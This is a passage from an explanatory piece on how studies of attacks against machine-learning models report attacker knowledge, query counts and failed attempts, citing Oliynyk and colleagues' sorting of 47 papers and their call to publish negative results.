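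They also consider it fair to compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. They sorted the 47 papers into 24 combinations of data, outputs and knowledge of the target's design. The largest group contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none. Ranking all 47 papers by number of queries would therefore mostly compare attackers in different situations.

Researchers should also check that their code matches the stated requirements. *Dagger* notes that many published implementations of attacks on models that analyse networks send the target the entire network but return answers only for selected items. Counting only the selected items would miss most of the data the attacker had to hold and send.

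The search for attacks that need fewer resources is the hardest entry to standardise. Researchers could list the methods and settings they tried, the smallest amounts of data they tested, and the attempts that failed. "The attack needs 2,000 examples" might mean that they tested 2,000 once and it worked. The figure is better evidence of the minimum if they also tried 500 and 1,000 examples, with four methods and 40 settings per method, and every attempt failed. Oliynyk and colleagues encourage researchers to publish such negative results, which would also save others from repeating the failed attempts.
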